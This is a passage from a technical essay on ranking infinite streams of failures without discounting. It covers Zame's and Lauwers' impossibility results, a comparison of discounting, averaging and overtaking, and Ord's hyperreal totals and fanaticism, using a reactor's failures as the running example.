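*Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) confirmed this by proving that the ranking cannot be measurable. Suppose two plants each fail independently with probability 1/2 at every step. If the ranking were measurable, the first plant's stream would have a definite probability of ranking higher. Swapping finitely many steps does not affect the ranking, so by the Hewitt–Savage law this probability is 0 or 1. By symmetry, the second plant's stream has the same probability of ranking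 higher. They cannot both rank higher, so both probabilities are 0 and the plants tie with probability 1.

Reversing the first plant's outcome at step 0, from failure to success or from success to failure, gives a new stream that is just as random as the old one, so it also ties with the second plant's stream with probability 1. But under Pareto, one of the first plant's two streams is better than the other, so they cannot both tie with the same stream.

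The Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, the usual foundation of mathematics, are not enough to prove or disprove that a complete ranking of this kind exists. This remains true after adding a weaker choice axiom that is enough for almost all of economics and classical analysis. With the full axiom of choice, one can prove that such a ranking exists. But Zame shows that even then, nobody can define a particular ranking and prove that it is complete and transitive and satisfies both principles.

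When rewards can take any value between 0 and 1, these theorems need only a weak form of Pareto, in which a stream is better if it is better at every step. This form is too weak when each step is either a failure or a non-failure, because it is then satisfied by an explicit rule, the worst-step rule, which scores any stream with a failure −1. So for these streams Zame assumes the full Pareto principle.

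Lauwers (2010) reaches a similar conclusion for streams of failures and non-failures by a different method. He requires that improving infinitely many steps makes a stream better, but only that improving finitely many doesn't make it worse. A complete ranking would then let us sort all infinite sets of steps into two classes, such that every infinite set has infinite subsets in both. Each class is called a non-Ramsey set, and the existence of such a set also requires some form of the axiom of choice.

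To construct it, we cut time into blocks at each step in an infinite set. One plant avoids failure only in the odd-numbered blocks, and another only in the even-numbered blocks. We put the set in class I if the second plant is better and in class II otherwise. Deleting the earliest cut from a set in class I swaps the two plants, except that one failure-free block is lost, so the remaining set is in class II. Lauwers shows that deleting suitable cuts from a set in class II gives a set in class I.

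Zame also claims that almost all pairs of streams tie under a complete ranking of this kind. In a correction also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen construct a counterexample in which almost no pairs tie, and confirm that the mistake does not affect Zame's other theorems. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020) shows that complete rankings need more of the axiom of choice than non-measurable or non-Ramsey sets do.

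### What each approach gives up

Each of the main approaches lacks at least one desirable property. In the table, "complete" means the rule can compare any two streams, and the long-run average is the lower limit of the average if the average does not converge.

| Approach | Finite anonymity | Pareto | Complete | Continuous, real-valued score | Explicit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
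| Long-run average | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overtaking | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Svensson's ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

For the reactor, giving up completeness does the least harm. Average overtaking still ranks all stationary policies in a finite MDP, and the pairs it leaves unranked have running totals more erratic than such policies produce. Discounting violates the requirement that motivated the problem, that a failure be equally bad at any time, and the long-run average is unaffected by any finite number of failures.

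None of these sacrifices is necessary if every possible stream has only finitely many failures. The undiscounted sum then satisfies finite anonymity and Pareto, compares every pair of streams, and assigns each stream a whole number.

### Adding up to an infinite number

*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) assigns every stream a number, which need not be a real number. Ord regards infinite totals as a technical problem with a technical solution, and so as a poor reason for discounting. Marcus Pivato explored the same method earlier, in a 2008 working paper.

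The method starts with the running totals of reward, which are −1, −2, −3, … for a plant that fails at every step. The ordinary undiscounted sum is the limit of these totals, minus infinity. Ord instead treats the whole sequence as a single number, called a hyperreal. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … is an infinite hyperreal called ω, so this plant's total is −ω.

Hyperreals are added and multiplied term by term. If the plant doesn't fail at step 0 but fails at every later step, its running totals are 0, −1, −2, and so on. Each is 1 higher than the total at the same step for a plant that fails at every step, so the overall total is −ω + 1. If two reactors both fail at every step, their combined total is −2ω.

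Removing a different failure should have the same effect. If the plant fails at every step except step 2, its running totals are −1, −2, −2, −3, −4, …. These differ from 0, −1, −2, −3, −4, … only in the first two positions. Ord therefore treats sequences as the same number if they differ in only finitely many positions, so the total is again −ω + 1.

Some sequences agree at infinitely many positions and also differ at infinitely many. To decide such cases, we need to say which sets of positions are "large". Two sequences are then the same number if they agree on a large set, and one number is greater than another if its sequence is greater on a large set. A free ultrafilter is a choice of large sets that follows four rules:

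- A set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large.
- A set that contains a large set is large.
- The overlap of two large sets is large.
- For every set, either the set or its complement is large, but not both.

Many free ultrafilters exist, but proving this requires a form of the axiom of choice, and nobody can describe one completely. Lauwers uses them in the same way to turn comparisons of running totals into a complete ranking.

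For many policies, the choice of ultrafilter makes no difference. For example, overhauling the old plant immediately gives a total of −0.01ω − 0.49, where the coefficient of ω is the long-run average and the finite part is the bias. Waiting a thousand steps before the overhaul gives −0.01ω − 10.49, and never overhauling gives −0.02ω. The total is a single number that includes the ten additional failures from waiting, which the long-run average omits.

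The method can also separate policies that tie under the undiscounted sum. In the single-failure version, plants with constant hazards of 0.01 and 0.000001 both have an undiscounted sum of −1, but their hyperreal totals are −1 + 0.99^ω and −1 + 0.999999^ω. Both totals are infinitesimally close to −1, and the second is higher. Someone who thinks the timing of a failure is irrelevant may not want this distinction, and Ord allows for rounding finite totals to the nearest real number, which would remove it.

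### Whether even and odd failures differ by 0 or 1

The choice of ultrafilter does matter for the even and odd plants, because the odd plant's lead is 1, 0, 1, 0, ….

Every ultrafilter counts either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered positions in this sequence as large. If the odd-numbered positions are large, the lead is 1 and the odd plant is better by one failure; if the even-numbered ones are, the lead is 0 and the plants are equally good. Nothing about the plants determines which answer is correct.

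Even with a fixed ultrafilter, the ranking depends on when counting starts. Adding one uneventful step to the start of both streams changes the lead from 1, 0, 1, 0, … to 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which swaps differences of 1 and 0. A ranking based on any single ultrafilter therefore violates stationarity.

Ord considers three responses. The first leaves such totals undefined, and the second chooses an ultrafilter and accepts that the choice is arbitrary. He prefers the third, which counts a claim as determinately true only if it holds for every ultrafilter. On this view, the odd plant is determinately at least as good as the even one, and the difference is determinately either 0 or 1, but the odd plant is not determinately better.

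This avoids an arbitrary choice but leaves the ranking incomplete. The ranking matches that of a strict form of overtaking, in which one running total must stay above the other from some step on. Ord acknowledges that overtaking is probably simpler for anyone who only needs a ranking. He defends hyperreal totals as numbers we can use in further calculations, just as π is easier to calculate with than a sequence of fractions approaching it.

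He also suggests averaging over ultrafilters, with half of them counting the odd-numbered positions as large. For the two plants this would give a difference of 1/2, as average overtaking and the 0-discount rule do. But he has not found a satisfactory way to define such an average.

The choice of ω is also a convention. Adding up to position ω includes every finite step, but so does adding up to ω/2. A plant that fails at every step would then have a total of −ω/2 instead of −ω. Ord says there is currently no principled reason to choose ω, though it may be enough to choose it as a unit, much as people once chose a metal rod to define the metre.

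### Inserted steps

Adding steps without a failure can change an infinite total. Suppose a plant that would have failed at every step is instead out of service at step 0 and fails at every later step. Its total rises from −ω to −ω + 1, although we could describe this as the same failures happening one step later. If successive failures do 1, 2, 3, … units of harm, the same delay raises the total by ω.

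Ord replies that any rule satisfying Pareto must have this feature. Delaying an endless series of equal failures by one step produces the same stream as preventing the first failure. Delaying the series of growing failures produces the same stream as reducing each failure's harm by one unit. If preventing a failure is an improvement, so is the delay, since nothing in the stream distinguishes the two.

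Inserting more and more steps between failures has a larger effect. If the plant fails only at square-numbered steps (1, 4, 9, 16, ...), its total is −√ω, rounded to a whole number. We can match these failures one to one with those of a plant that fails at every step, yet the total loss is infinitely smaller. This seems reasonable for a reactor, because the time between failures keeps growing.

The order of addition is harder to justify when an infinite total comes from probabilities. The hidden defect discussed earlier causes 2ᵏ failures with probability 1/2ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each k contributes one expected failure, so adding up over k gives ω. Ord instead adds up over the possible numbers of failures, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, of which only 2, 4, 8, … contribute. This gives log₂ω, rounded down, which is infinitely smaller than ω. He suggests adding up over probability instead, with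 the outcomes arranged from worst to best, but does not develop this version.

### Small chances of endless failure

If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that every step will be a failure, the expected total is −ω/1,000,000,000. This is worse than any finite number of certain failures, so an operator who maximises the total would accept a million certain failures to remove the risk. Philosophers call this fanaticism. The ordinary undiscounted sum has the same problem, and it also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of endless failure as no worse, because both totals are minus infinity. Hyperreal totals at least make the second risk a million times worse.

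These comparisons violate the continuity axiom of expected-utility theory. A single failure is worse than no failures and better than endless failure, but it is as bad as a chance of endless failure only if that chance is 1/ω, which is smaller than any positive real number. Ord considers it reasonable either to drop the axiom or to allow infinitesimal probabilities. Without the axiom, the standard argument for ranking gambles by expected value no longer works.

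Ord accepts that his theory is fanatical but replies that very large finite values raise similar problems. His best guess is that the solution is a limit on what morality demands, so that choosing the worse option may be permissible. This reply is of limited use to a reactor's operator, who needs to know how much to spend on reducing a tiny risk.

A known end date makes the risk small again. If the plant has 14,600 steps left, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure at each step adds only 0.0000146 expected failures. But if the plant's lifetime is uncertain, the expected number of failures can still be infinite, even when the plant is certain to close eventually. Suppose the plant closes permanently with the same probability p after every step, and p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.01. The expected lifetime is finite for each possible p, at 1/p steps, but the average of 1/p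 is infinite. If p is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 0.00001 and 0.01, the average is about 691 steps.
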